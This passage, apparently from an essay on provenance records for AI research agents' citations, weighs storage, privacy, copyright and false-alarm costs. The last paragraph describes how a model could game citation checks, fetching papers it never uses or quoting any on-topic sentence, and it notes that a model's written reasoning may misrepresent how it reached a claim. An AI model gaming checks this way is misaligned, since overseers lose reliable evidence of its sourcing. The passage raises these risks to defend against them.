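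The proposal's source records contain an identifier, a DOI or address, an excerpt and a time, but no version, content hash or reading depth. Rasheed and colleagues correctly argue that logs alone aren't enough, because they show what an agent did but not why. The proposal's reasoning steps don't reliably show why either if the model writes them, because they are then its own account of how it reached the claim.

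Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a report can score well for overall quality even if readers can't verify its individual citations.

### The costs of keeping records

Storing the text an agent retrieves takes little space. In the *CITECHOICE* experiment, the agent made 346 searches for 129 questions, and each search returned five pages of up to 10,000 characters. That is at most 17.3 million characters, or about 134 kilobytes of plain text per question. A service with a million such questions a day would store up to 134 gigabytes daily.

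Privacy is a more serious problem, because a log of searches and papers can reveal an unpublished idea, a planned patent or an illness. Replacing each DOI with its hash would hardly help, because anyone could hash all the DOIs in Crossref and look for matches. Keeping the log on the user's machine and deleting it after a set time would protect users better, but an outside auditor could then see the log only if the user shared it.

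Digital Science's MCP server turns plain-language questions into database queries, so it must receive at least the question that the model sends. Yet the company writes that applications connected through MCP can't see researchers' prompts.

Copyright affects what the record can contain. Storing whole papers is straightforward under a CC BY licence, but may need permission when the publisher has reserved all rights. Short quotations are usually safer, though the rules differ between countries. A host could store only the hash and the position of the passage, and a reader with access to the same file could then check the citation. But if the file disappears, nobody can recover the passage.

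False alarms add up in long answers. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good citations, an answer with 20 good citations has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At the 0.3% rate that Hu and colleagues measured for intact receipts, the chance is about 6%. Deterministic checks can therefore run on every answer, while using a model to check whether sources support the claims is more useful for deciding which citations a person should read first.

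Models may also learn to satisfy the checks. If training rewards citations that appear in the log, the easiest strategy is to fetch every paper before citing it, whether or not the text affects the answer. A model could pass a passage check just as easily by quoting any sentence on the right topic. Singha Roy and colleagues found that supplying the full text improved reports only modestly, so extra fetches alone would probably not improve accuracy much. Developers can make fetching papers without using them less rewarding by occasionally running the test that Abbas and colleagues used, which would expose models that do this.
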